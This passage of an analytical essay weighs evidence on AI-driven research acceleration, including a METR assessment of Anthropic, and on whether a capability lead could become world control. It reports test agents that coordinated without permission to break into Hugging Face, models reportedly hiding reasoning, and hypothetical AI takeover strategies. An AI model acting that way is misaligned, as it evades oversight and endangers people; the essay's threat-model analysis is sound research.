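The story is best compared with the economists' equation over the six months in which the multiplier rises from 4 to 50. Suppose software efficiency would triple each year without AI's help, and take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages behind Ho and Whitfill's estimates from published papers. Under the equation, the multiplier then rises from 4 to 50 in about six and a half months, close to the date in the story. Halving both exponents leaves r unchanged but lengthens the rise to about 13 months. If r is below 1,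 or if computing power limits research as it does with moderate substitution, the multiplier falls.

The pace in *AI 2027* is possible under one of the recent models, but only with favourable numbers, particularly an oddly high λ, above 1. One possible reply is that the equation counts only the extra work better AIs would do, and that they would also choose better experiments. That could be true, but nobody has measured how much difference better choices would make.

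In early 2026, a follow-up to AI 2027 by the same team graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. It found that measurable progress had run at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace, while most predictions about what AI would be like were on schedule. If progress continued at that slower pace from the scenario's publication, the superhuman programmer would arrive around March 2028 instead of March 2027.

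A year's delay would hardly affect the argument for a fast takeoff. The grading covered a period when people still did nearly all the important research, so it tested only the predictions about the lead-up to the takeoff. After a late start, OpenBrain's multiplier could still rise from 4 to 50 in six months, or it could stay near 4 for years because the company ran short of computers.

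## What has been measured inside AI companies

The multipliers in *AI 2027* are guesses, and until late 2026 nobody outside a leading AI company could check them against internal data. In August 2026, Anthropic let METR's staff examine its records to find out how much AI was speeding up its research. On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Most of the METR staff who worked on it concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason.

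### How METR did the assessment

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an article on a small news site, puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR saw test scores for models Anthropic hadn't released, along with figures on training compute, staff numbers, the amount of new code and the cost of running AI agents. It also held about 15 interviews with important staff. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse the data.

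Anthropic withheld from METR a few pieces of information it considered too sensitive, and some subjects were avoided in the interviews. METR also didn't ask to try the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's own scores for them.

Before publication, Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't already public. METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had removed material and whether the conclusions depended on it. They did, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

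METR compared Anthropic's progress in October 2026 with its progress between March 2024 and October 2025. Its estimate of a doubling applies to "well-specified tasks", which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade, such as repairing a program until it passes a set of tests. METR was less sure about broader and vaguer work. It said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 times or 3 times. Some of the team disagreed with the main conclusion.

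Even a doubling of the pace of progress surprised METR. Ideas get harder to find and progress depends heavily on computing power, so METR would have expected Anthropic to need a remarkable increase in some other input to progress much faster.

### What the test scores can show

The only large piece of evidence that METR could publish in detail is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that Anthropic's models climbed the index 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to METR, as reported in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, the company seems to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the previous two years.

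This result depends heavily on the unreleased models. Looking only at the models on sale, someone could argue that the trend jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise hardly changed. Anthropic had already given a figure of 1.7 in the technical document for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR says its own figure is higher because it includes newer models. Those models' scores make a lasting change more plausible than a single jump, although a few months of extra data can't rule out a temporary change.

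*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, by the AI business commentator Markus Brinsa (2026), reports that the confidence interval covers only errors in the models' individual scores. It therefore leaves out some of the most important uncertainty. When METR tried other assumptions about how the difficulty of the test questions was distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

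Estimates of how fast models are improving depend on how much harder each test is than the one before. Suppose that tests come in ten levels, and that each new model passes one level more than the last. If the levels are equally far apart in difficulty, progress is steady, but if the last five are twice as far apart as the first five, the same results mean that the pace of progress has doubled. Analysts can't measure these distances directly, so they have to infer them from how other models did on the same questions. Chalmers had the same problem when he tried to say what "10 per cent more intelligent" meant.

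A ratio of 1.1 would mean Anthropic had barely accelerated. METR settled on a figure near 2 partly because of its other evidence, most of which is not public.

The comparison also depends on the earlier period, and METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. In another invented example, if Anthropic gained 10 points a year in that period while a typical company gained 13, a new rate of 19 points would be 1.9 times Anthropic's old rate but only about 1.5 times the typical one. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR reportedly offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the lower figure is right for the industry, AI progress as a whole has still sped up, but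 by much less than the Anthropic figure suggests.

Progress can also speed up for reasons that have little to do with AI improving itself. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability and checked how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The main cause was the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. People found that method, and it sped up progress whether or not AI was helping with the research.

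### How much of the acceleration came from AI

Anthropic's training compute was still growing, but METR was confident that faster growth in compute had not caused the acceleration. This makes the result more relevant to recursive self-improvement, because methods must have improved much faster than before. Suppose growing compute and better methods each used to account for half of all progress. If total progress doubles while the contribution from compute stays the same, the contribution from better methods has to triple.

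METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, which is different from doing 80 per cent of the research. If the pace doubled from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase and other causes for 0.2. Without AI, Anthropic's pace would have been about 1.2, so AI raised it by about two-thirds.

The 80 per cent figure is a shaky judgement. METR thought other causes had probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of it was due to AI, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

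Interviews showed more clearly what AI was doing. In Brinsa's account, one researcher recalled that programming a single idea could take a day or two, so some experiments never got done. With AI's help, people now tried far more ideas. METR heard that most of the gain still came from AI assisting people, but saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

AI agents run on chips, so a company that wants more help from them has to pay for more computing time. METR's finding about training compute doesn't show how much of Anthropic's speed-up came from this spending. OpenAI has rapidly increased the computing power it gives to coding agents, which suggests that the amounts can grow very quickly. Some of the progress that METR credits to AI could therefore depend on a budget that can't keep rising at the same rate.

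Even so, METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data that would stop further progress in the next twelve months. METR's assessment had changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it wasn't confident in its latest view. Because Anthropic removed the underlying analysis, sceptics such as Thorstad can't check whether METR considered the right possible bottlenecks.

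### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's staff reported far larger gains in informal polls that METR examined on Slack, the company's messaging system, where people voted by adding an emoji to a message. On average, those who used the most capable internal model in October said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, that was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

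A person can work twelve times as fast at some tasks while the company advances only twice as fast. For example, a project might need 100 days without AI, with 55 days of programming and analysis and 45 days of waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the programming and analysis twelve times faster, they take under five days. The waiting still takes 45, so the project takes about 50 days, half as long as before.

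Extra work also brings diminishing returns. Researchers usually try the most promising extra experiments first, and the twelfth may be one that nobody would have bothered with when programming took more work. In the earlier example with moderate substitution between researchers and computers, research effort rose with the cube root of the number of researchers, so twelve times as much labour would raise it about 2.3-fold.

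People's sincere estimates of their own productivity can be far off. In a trial METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, when it had actually made them 19 per cent slower. AI has improved enormously since then, so the trial doesn't show that today's tools slow people down.

METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and individual productivity isn't the same as a company's rate of progress. In May, METR (2026) had similarly criticized a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size and the framing of its questions. It also thought the report had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of the research itself.

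The two numbers are compatible, but neither confirms the other, and the polls provide little evidence for or against METR's estimate. If anything, the rise from about 6 to 12 in a few months is a reason for caution, since nobody has found a matching jump in how fast Anthropic's models improve.

### What the companies report about themselves

Anthropic had been publishing its own figures before METR's assessment. In a June 2026 post, "When AI builds itself", it said that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. It also said that contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024.

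In a July 2026 note, METR researcher Thomas Kwa tried to work out what this meant for research as a whole (Kwa, 2026). He assumed that a line of code was still as useful and concise as before 2025. Under that assumption, every economic model he tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher could produce. Others at METR disagreed with him.

The size of the effect depends on how much of research consists of coding. In one common kind of economic model, research output rises with the amount of code raised to the power of coding's share of the work. Eight times as much code then gives twice as much research if coding's share is a third, but only about 1.5 times as much if it is a fifth. The estimate also depends heavily on Kwa's assumption about quality. AI makes long programs very easy to produce, so people may merge many things that they would once have considered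 a waste of time.

In September, Anthropic introduced an R&D Automation Index, which tries to measure who leads its AI research. It put the share that Claude "leads" at 26 per cent in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Claude's leading role still involves human supervision, so this need not contradict what METR heard about AI mainly assisting people. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the same blind spots could affect both the research and the ratings.

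The forecaster Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's automation data and concluded that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and could be close to doing all of it by the end of that year. But half a year of data is very little to extrapolate from, and developers hand over the easiest work first. A rise from 1 to 26 per cent might therefore be a poor guide to the last 26 per cent, which could include the decisions that determine whether the rest is worth doing.

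OpenAI made similar claims in "Research acceleration", also from September, where it said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". This means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security, a technology news site, reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Agents that need this much help can still be very useful, but it would be misleading to count every success as independent work.

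OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It has an interest in sounding close to that goal, and no outside group has published an assessment of OpenAI comparable to METR's work at Anthropic.

In September, the technology writer Ramez Naam doubted that any of this amounted to an explosion. In "Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?", he read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If he's right, the flat results matter more than another gain on a set of short problems, because the argument for recursive self-improvement depends on AI getting better at research. But a model can save people a lot of time on a task it can't finish alone, so researchers may be getting extra help even if the success rate is flat. Naam was also writing before METR published evidence from Anthropic's unreleased models.

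### A test on unpublished research

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on harder material in "Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?" (July 2026). They gave research questions from two unpublished projects for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the projects' original authors rejected both of the resulting papers. Kirgis's team repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar result.

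Two projects are a very small sample, and researchers may judge someone else's answer to their own question harshly. Still, the pattern fits METR's finding better than it first appears to. Agents that can do the engineering but can't produce a good paper would speed up a laboratory where people choose the ideas and judge the results. They couldn't yet replace those people, which is the weakness Salvaggio describes.

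### Redactions and investors

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, but the public version contains much less. METR says readers have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Much of the omitted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, so another group might have reached a different conclusion from the same data.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

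His reason is serious. If a technique doubles the pace of research, publishing it could speed up the race METR worries about. But secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead, and the public can't tell which redactions serve which purpose. A second independent group could check the full report without publishing it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports a stronger remedy, a congressional subpoena of Anthropic.

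The timing is also a reason for suspicion. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public later in November, in what could be the largest offering ever. A claim that the company is improving its product twice as fast as before would appeal to investors. McCandlish says the work with METR began earlier in the year, in anticipation of faster progress.

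Anthropic's previous statements were not simply exaggerations. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

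The difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless given such large uncertainty, and METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. It concluded that the public version had understated the acceleration overall. In the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR staff agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been passed.

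### From a doubled pace to an explosion

If METR's estimate is about right, a doubled pace is strong evidence that AI now contributes substantially to its own development. It is much weaker evidence of an explosion, a term Chan and colleagues use for years of progress in months or less. At twice the old pace, five years of progress still take two and a half years.

How much progress comes next depends on whether the pace keeps rising. If it stays at twice the old rate, the next three years will bring six years' worth of progress at that old rate. If it doubles each year, to 4, 8 and then 16 times the old rate, they will bring 28 years' worth. METR's measurement is consistent with both scenarios, because it compares one period with another and can't show how the ratio will change.

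Mowshowitz thinks that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and that events are running several months ahead of *AI 2027*. The scenario's multiplier covers only progress in algorithms, so it can't be compared directly with an acceleration that also includes compute. If compute and better algorithms used to contribute equally, and AI caused 80 per cent of a twofold acceleration, then AI roughly doubled the contribution from algorithms. That is between the scenario's multipliers of 1.5 for early 2026 and 4 for March 2027, and it matches the early part of the scenario, before the steps on which fast-takeoff advocates and gradualists disagree most.

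A pace of 2 also doesn't meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, which requires progress to keep speeding up without more people or computing power. Anthropic was hiring and its training compute was still growing. To test the condition, METR would have to separate the effect of better AI from that of added staff and compute, and repeat this after the next few models.

Those models may come quickly. The Indian Express lists three unreleased ones that finished training, one in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October. The gaps are only a month or two, but they aren't necessarily generation times in Ord's sense, because training runs can overlap. The third model may have been well under way before the second could help design it. The useful figure would be the time from when staff start using one model to when they start using a successor it helped build.

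Better measurements would also have to cover tasks without clear answers. Ball's question about who specifies the tasks remains open and can't be resolved with an index of gradable problems. Anthropic could keep improving at twice its old pace while people still chose nearly all the questions. The pace could also rise sharply if AI learned to choose them well, and the scores METR was able to publish would give little warning.

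## Whether a lead in capability becomes control of the world

An AI company could speed up its research enormously and still have to obey the law, pay for its electricity and compete with other companies. For the story to end in conquest, the leader also needs what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. As Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of Bostrom's book, describes the idea, one project might get so far ahead that it could achieve its goals on a global scale, whatever they were. The argument has three steps:

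1. A project's lead in time, multiplied by its rate of progress, gives its lead in capability.
2. A large enough lead in capability gives it more power than anyone who might resist.
3. It uses that power to take control.

The first step is mostly arithmetic, but the other two depend on factories, armies, laws and motives, which no test of an AI can measure. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn that evidence for one step toward catastrophe doesn't automatically support the others.

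### What a four-month lead is worth

According to Epoch AI, the best score on its Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a company four months ahead of its rival leads by about 4.7 points. That is the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 Pro, which OpenAI released four months apart in 2025, and it would not have enabled anyone to conquer a country.

At ten times that pace, a four-month lead equals 47 points, more than the gap between GPT-4, the best model of March 2023, and GPT-5.5 Pro, the best of April 2026.

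The larger gap takes a while to open. Suppose that a company's AI research becomes ten times as fast once its models reach a certain threshold, and that the leader reaches it four months before its rival. Suppose also that both companies run out of improvements 93.3 points above the threshold. The table shows how far each company is above or below the threshold.

| Months since the leader sped up | Leader | Rival | Gap |
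|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4.7 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 23.3 | −2.3 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 46.7 | 0 | 46.7 |
| 8 | 93.3 | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| 10 | 93.3 | 70.0 | 23.3 |
| 12 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 0 |

The gap grows tenfold in the first four months, although the rival never falls more than four months behind.

A lead ten times as long would have the same effect as progress ten times as fast, but the longer lead is much harder to get. At today's pace, a company would have to stay 40 months ahead while competitors hired its staff and studied its products. If the pace rises tenfold, a two-month lead is worth 23 points, five times as much as a four-month lead is worth now.

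The last rows of the table show how the leader can lose all its gains. Brundage quotes Yoshua Bengio as saying in 2015 that AI research might one day hit a wall of complexity, leaving computers about as smart as people but with quicker access to knowledge. (Bengio has since co-authored Chan and colleagues' paper on the intelligence explosion.) If there is a wall, the leader reaches it first and the others catch up. In the table, the leader has a year from the speed-up to turn its lead into something lasting, and it is at full strength for only the middle four months.

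Index points also don't measure power. Nobody knows whether a side whose AI scored 47 points higher than its opponent's would win a war, or whether a 10-point lead would be enough.

### How long leads have lasted

So far, no model has stayed in front for long. Epoch AI calculates that GPT-4 led its index for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. Seventeen models led between then and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks. The margins were often small too. In Epoch AI's June data, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, and the uncertainty in either score was far larger than that difference.

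However, these figures are for individual models, and a company can replace its own leading model with a newer one. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until o1 replaced it, and o1 led for another 98, so OpenAI led for more than six months. Epoch AI also counts any increase in the score, however small, as a change of leader, and says that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

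The leading AI models have been only months ahead of their followers. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the numbers that training produced. From January to May 2026, the best of these models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, according to Epoch AI. The four-month figure comes from a generous test, which counts an open model as having caught up unless the older closed model is significantly better. A stricter test gives six months, and 8 points is nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year. The true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests. Epoch AI also reports that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

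These leads are short compared with the one the conquest story assumes, and they fit Hanson's expectation that no single project will get far ahead of all the others. But most of them date from years when people did nearly all the research and the leading companies improved at similar rates. If one company's AI began to improve itself rapidly, its competitors would have to match much faster progress than they ever have before. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has doubled might be an early sign of this, or the other companies might be speeding up too.

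A steady lag in time could also hide a growing gap in capability. If the best models began to improve twice as fast and open models still trailed by four months, that gap would double.

### Models that stay inside the company

Epoch AI can score a model only if there are enough public test results for it, and it notes that the leading companies don't always release their best models. The gap between companies could therefore be much larger than it looks. Suppose one company releases a model that scores 160 and keeps back one that scores 175, while its rival releases one that scores 159 and keeps back one that scores 165. The public would see a gap of 1 point, although the companies' best models are 10 points apart.

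By late 2026, more than two dozen sources had told Axios that the gap between AI's power and people's control of it was widening dangerously fast (Mills 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Business Today's *Stop training new models* reports that the unreleased models are far more capable than the public ones, and that one option under discussion is to limit them to business, scientific and mathematical uses. These are employees' impressions, and outsiders have no test scores to check them against.

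An unreleased model can also help its owner get further ahead. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. He wrote that GPT-6 Astra was probably the company's biggest competitive advantage before its general release, and that it let his team bring some plans forward by six months. By mid-August, OpenAI's researchers were using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. An executive's boast about a new product is weak evidence, and it's easier to bring a product launch forward than a discovery. But if Sottiaux is right, the company with the best model can use it to build the next one before anyone else has access.

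Dario Amodei has proposed a law that would make a company wait before using a new model to help develop a more capable one. The wait would be 60 to 90 days at first and perhaps much longer later, according to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*. With a 90-day wait, a company could complete only about four generations a year, even if training took no time. Patel would also require the company to make the model available to the public for at least 90 days before using it this way.

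His amendment would shrink the hidden gap and reduce the risk of one company getting far ahead, because rivals and outside researchers could use the same model during the wait. But it could also increase the risk of misuse, because it would give criminals access to systems that some of their developers think nobody should release.

### From capability to power

Suppose one project gets 47 points ahead. Its AI runs in data centres that need electricity, spare parts, chips and people to maintain them. It might design an excellent military drone in an afternoon, but somebody still has to obtain the materials, build the drones and find the faults in the first ones. If the factory takes two years to build, a rival may have an equally good design before it opens.

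An AI that wanted to get rid of people would also have a reason to wait, because it would destroy its own supplies if it acted before robots could run the mines, power stations and chip factories. Waiting would give people more time to notice, but the AI could use the same time to make itself harder to do without. Sienicki and Sienicki add that extinction needs a separate argument, because people live in many places and circumstances and some might survive even an enormous disaster. Control of the world doesn't require extinction, so it is easier to achieve.

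Bostrom's defenders can reply that a brilliant planner wouldn't need to build much. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, argues that software alone might be enough, through cyberattacks, intelligence analysis, very good propaganda, and better control of existing drones and missile defences. He imagines a war in which both armies are human but only one has AI advisers. That army wins, and its advisers end up as the real rulers.

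AI agents have already worked together to attack computers. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI did not discover that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. The episode is good evidence that AI systems can coordinate without permission before their owners notice, but much weaker evidence that they could rule a country, which requires millions of people to keep obeying.

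Better planning can make up for a shortage of resources, but only to a point. The best chess program can beat any human from an equal position, but it will lose to an ordinary player if it starts with few enough pieces. An AI that already managed a country's power grid and army would start with plenty of resources, while one confined to a single building would have to rely on people to get almost everything it needed.

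### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Kokotajlo's *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* criticises a simple model of military takeover, in which a would-be conqueror needs more power than everyone else put together. Its best evidence that a small force can win comes from the sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men and brought down the Aztec Empire within about two years. Francisco Pizarro conquered the Incas with even fewer. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, seized ports around the Indian Ocean so that Portugal could control its trade.

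All three had some better technology, but Kokotajlo doesn't think that was enough by itself. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's weapons and training could have taken Mexico. He thinks the invaders also had more experience of this sort of war, so they knew which allies to seek, which promises they could break and when to kidnap an emperor. Similarly, an AI might need to be only somewhat better than people at technology, strategy and diplomacy to take control.

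The obvious objection is that disease helped the conquerors. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*, a history textbook chapter, says that smallpox helped Cortés take the Aztec capital as much as military resources and strategy did. Kokotajlo answers that disease didn't help Afonso, and that even if it destroyed nine-tenths of the Aztecs' strength, a force outnumbered a thousand to one would still have been outnumbered a hundred to one. But a country that loses nine-tenths of its people probably loses much more than nine-tenths of its strength, because its commanders die and nobody knows whom to obey. And Afonso mostly captured trading ports, which is much less than conquering India.

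Cortés also had tens of thousands of the Aztecs' local enemies fighting beside him, so the 500 Spaniards were a small part of a large army. This makes his victory less miraculous but more relevant to AI, because a system without a body would also have to recruit people who had their own reasons to help. It suggests a defence too, since a country with fewer bitter internal enemies offers an invader fewer allies.

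Three famous conquerors aren't enough to show how often small forces win. Kokotajlo argues that he isn't picking a few successes from many attempts, because the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas. After reading several history books, he said that his overall opinion hadn't changed. His cases refute the idea that a conqueror must begin with most of the world's power, but they don't show that a modest advantage is usually enough, and none of the three conquerors came close to controlling the world.

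When American warships arrived in 1853, Japan was far behind in military technology, but it had decades to buy, copy and improve Western weapons, and it defeated Russia in 1905. The Aztecs had only about two years between the arrival of the Spanish and their own defeat. If AI progressed slowly, countries that fell behind might have time to do what Japan did, but in a takeoff of a few months their position would be closer to that of the Aztecs.

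### Control by the people who own the system

Forethought and Chan et al. both warn that a decisive advantage could also belong to the people who control the AI. Owners would start with things an AI would have to acquire, such as money, legal rights, employees and friends in government. A company has ruled a country before. In 1757, Robert Clive of the East India Company won the Battle of Plassey largely because he had persuaded an enemy commander to change sides, and within a decade the company was collecting Bengal's taxes. The British government took over the company's territories in 1858.

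An AI company's home government would probably act long before the company could turn its lead into control of the world. Data centres are large and hard to move, and a state can cut off their power, arrest the executives or take over the company. The company's lead might therefore quickly become its government's lead, and the outcome would depend on whether courts, voters and soldiers could still restrain that government.

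The owners would also have to trust the AI. According to Business Today, researchers haven't found reliable ways to control the unreleased models in internal tests, and some models reportedly hide their reasoning. If a leader used such a system to seize power, it might pursue different goals from theirs. This is an obstacle today, but progress in making AI obedient would remove it, so research that reduces the danger of an AI takeover could also make it easier for people to seize power using AI.

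Employees are another check, as the people who spoke to Axios have shown. That check gets weaker as a company needs fewer employees.

Forethought suggests spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and letting many parties keep access to the best models. A leader who needed parts from five other countries couldn't easily defy them. But spreading powerful AI widely also makes it more likely that someone will use it to build a biological weapon.

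Someone with the power to take control of the world might not use it. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it didn't try to conquer the world. It had few bombs at first, its people were tired of war, and many of its leaders would have thought such an attack monstrous. This restraint is encouraging, but it's a single case involving a democracy, and an AI or a dictator might not share those leaders' scruples.

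### Observations that would favour each side

Regular scores for the best internal models at every leading company would be the most useful evidence about the first step, even if only an independent body could see them. Bostrom's argument would look much stronger if one company's lead in points kept growing over several generations of models without its rivals slowing down or speeding up, while Hanson's would look much stronger if several companies sped up within a few weeks of one another and the gaps between them stayed small.

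Evidence on the second step would come from what AI systems can obtain and keep. Bostrom's view would gain support if an AI acquired money and computers without permission and kept them for months while people tried to take them back. Factories that could build more factories with hardly any human help would be a more serious sign, because they would remove the main reason an AI needs people. His view would be weaker if systems far better than people at planning and persuasion kept failing for ordinary reasons, such as late deliveries, suspicious officials and allies who changed their minds.

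Testing whether an AI obeys its owners would help show who would hold power. If it reliably followed their orders, including illegal ones, a takeover by humans would be a greater worry than a takeover by the AI. An AI that refused illegal orders but accepted correction would make both harder.
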